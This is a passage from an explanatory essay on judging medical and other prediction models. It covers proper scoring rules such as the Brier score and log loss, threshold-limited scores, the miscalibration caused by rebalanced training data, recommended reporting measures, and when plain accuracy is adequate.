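Good calibration isn't enough either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, the companion paper by Flores and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Someone who announced a 1.8% chance of a tornado in every district, twice a day, would have been perfectly calibrated over Finley's three months, but the forecasts would have been useless.

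Proper scoring rules take account of both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the true probability. The squared (Brier) and logarithmic penalties from the volcano example both qualify. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% and a forecaster states *q*. The expected squared penalty is

0.3 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.7 × *q*²,

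which is smallest when *q* is 0.3. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4*q*, and the forecaster would do best by saying 0%. Accuracy is no better in this respect, since it treats every forecast below 50% as the same "no".

The average squared penalty for Finley's forecasts depends heavily on the probabilities they are taken to state. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, the penalty is just his error rate, 0.034. Stating 1.8% every time would have given a penalty of 0.018. But if his alarms are read as a 28% chance and his other forecasts as 0.9%, which is how often tornadoes actually followed them, the penalty falls to 0.015, 14.2% below that of the constant forecast. For a calibrated yes-or-no forecaster, this proportional reduction always equals Doolittle's score, which was 0.142 for Finley.

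### Averaging over every possible cost

The Brier score has another meaning, which makes it easier to see what it assumes. Take a case in which the event happens and the forecast was *s*. Every user whose threshold is above *s* fails to act, and each of them is charged 1 − *c* for the miss. Adding up these charges over all thresholds from *s* to 1 gives (1 − *s*)²/2, which is half the squared penalty. The same sum for a non-event gives *s*²/2. Half the Brier score is therefore the average regret of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. (Flores and colleagues leave out the half, which makes no difference to rankings.)

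The logarithmic penalty, called log loss in machine learning, also adds up regret over all thresholds, but with a weight of 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)], so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Log loss therefore suits people who worry about rare disasters, or about rare but very expensive false alarms. However, one confident mistake can dominate the score, as in the volcano example.

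Neither average has much to do with any particular decision. Flores and colleagues report that Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected to the Brier score in 2017 because it includes cost ratios that no doctor would consider plausible. Half of its thresholds are above 50%, where a false alarm counts as worse than a miss. For the prostate biopsies discussed earlier, the reasonable thresholds ran from about 2% to 20%, which is less than a fifth of the range. Assel and colleagues preferred net benefit, calculated at the thresholds relevant to the decision.

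Flores and colleagues accept the objection and narrow the range of thresholds. The user picks the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, and the score averages regret only between them. To calculate the score, they move any forecast outside the range to the nearer end, compute the Brier score, and subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment.

They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, for deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for taking it range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, built with the program XGBoost, was tuned in training for a threshold of 2%.

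| | Standard XGBoost | XGBoost adjusted to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score, all thresholds | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss, all thresholds | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

Lower penalties are better. The adjusted model is clearly worse when judged over all thresholds, but its penalties are about a fifth lower for the decision doctors face. This is one example on one data set, and all the models ranked patients poorly, but it is enough to show that choosing a model by its full Brier score can lead to the wrong choice. Someone has to choose the shorter range, however, and a developer who does so after seeing the results could pick the one that makes the product look best.

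### Rebalancing the training data

Developers who worry about rare events often change the training data instead of the measure. They discard non-events, or repeat events, until the two are equally common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* says that developers deliberately train many medical models on more balanced data than doctors will see.

Rebalancing the training data distorts calibration. In the surgical example, about 56 patients have no complication for each one who does, so a program trained on equal numbers of each would multiply everyone's predicted odds of a complication by about 56.

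| True risk | Risk according to the rebalanced program |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 40% | 97% |

A hospital that applied its 5% threshold to these numbers would monitor all 10,000 patients. The ROC area would still be 0.835, so a developer who checked only the ROC area would not notice the problem.

The damage is easy to repair if somebody remembers to do it. Dividing the odds by 56 restores the true risks, and Flores and colleagues give the general version of this correction. It assumes that patients with a complication look the same in the training data as in the hospital, that patients without one do too, and that only the proportions of the two groups differ. It also assumes that the program learned the probabilities properly from the balanced data. That is harder if the developer balanced the data by discarding patients without a complication, since in this example 98%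 of them would have to be discarded.

Some developers skip the correction and flag anyone above 50% on the rebalanced scale. This is the same as setting the threshold on the true scale at the base rate, 1.75%, which assumes that a missed complication is 56 times as bad as a false alarm. Here it happens to flag the same 1,000 patients as the hospital's 5% threshold, but with more finely graded risks it would flag too many.

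Van Calster and colleagues think rare events have received too much attention, because a disease's rarity does not indicate how bad the errors are.

### What the medical guidance recommends

The guide by Van Calster and colleagues judges 32 measures by two tests. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe only the statistics or account correctly for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures pass both tests, and F1 is the only one that fails both. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the other scores based on a single cutoff fail the first test unless the threshold is 50% or the base rate, which is rare in medicine. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in a Lancet journal with the same recommendations.

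ADNEX shows why the first test matters. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities, which had been too low. At the usual 10% threshold, the corrected model caught more of the cancers but also flagged more benign tumours. The correction improved all the strictly proper measures. But accuracy, F1 and most of the other summary scores got markedly worse, so a team that relied on them would have kept the faulty probabilities.

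The guide recommends reporting four things together:

- the ROC area;
- a calibration plot;
- net benefit, with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for people with and without the disease.

Andrew Vickers, one of its authors, helped to invent decision curves, so the third item is no surprise, but the reasons for it are sound. ADNEX's ROC area of 0.91 is high, but it doesn't measure how much the model improves on giving every woman the advanced operation. Before the correction, the model flagged 578 of the 894 women at the 10% threshold, including 414 of the 434 with cancer. Its benefit over advanced surgery for everyone was equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any cancers.

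Net benefit can also mislead when used alone, because it counts overdiagnosed cases as true positives. A screening test that found three harmless tumours in every 100 people and never gave a false alarm would help nobody, but its net benefit would be 0.03, the same as the prostate test's at a 10% threshold.

### When accuracy is a good choice

Flores and colleagues name three conditions for using accuracy: equal error costs, a stable base rate, and agreement on the trade-off. They think real decisions rarely meet all three. Decisions that do may be more common outside medicine and criminal justice, in the many tasks where neither answer matters more than the other.

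Suppose a packing plant has to sort apples from pears, and tests two programs on 500 of each.

| | Apples put with pears | Pears put with apples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 40 | 40 | 92% |
| Second program | 30 | 70 | 90% |

The second program misplaces 10 fewer apples and 30 more pears. It is the better choice only if a misplaced apple is more than three times as bad as a misplaced pear. Even without knowing the exact costs, the plant's manager can be fairly sure that a misplaced apple isn't that much worse, and can safely go by accuracy.

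However, the base rate has to stay the same. If nine tenths of next month's fruit are apples, the first program will still be 92% accurate, but the second will rise to 93.2%. The ranking by accuracy then reverses, as it should for someone who minds both mistakes equally. Anyone relying on last month's figure would still choose the first program.

Accuracy also has two advantages over more sophisticated measures. First, it always assumes a benefit-cost ratio of 1, so users can tell at once whether that assumption suits them. The ratio behind the Peirce score changes with the base rate, and the ratios behind F1 and the correlation coefficient change with both the base rate and the classifier. Second, accuracy is easy to understand. The plant's manager can take 92% to mean 80 misplaced pieces of fruit in every thousand, and can check by looking in the boxes. Van Calster and colleagues, who criticize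 accuracy, concede that F1 and the correlation coefficient are not as easy to interpret.
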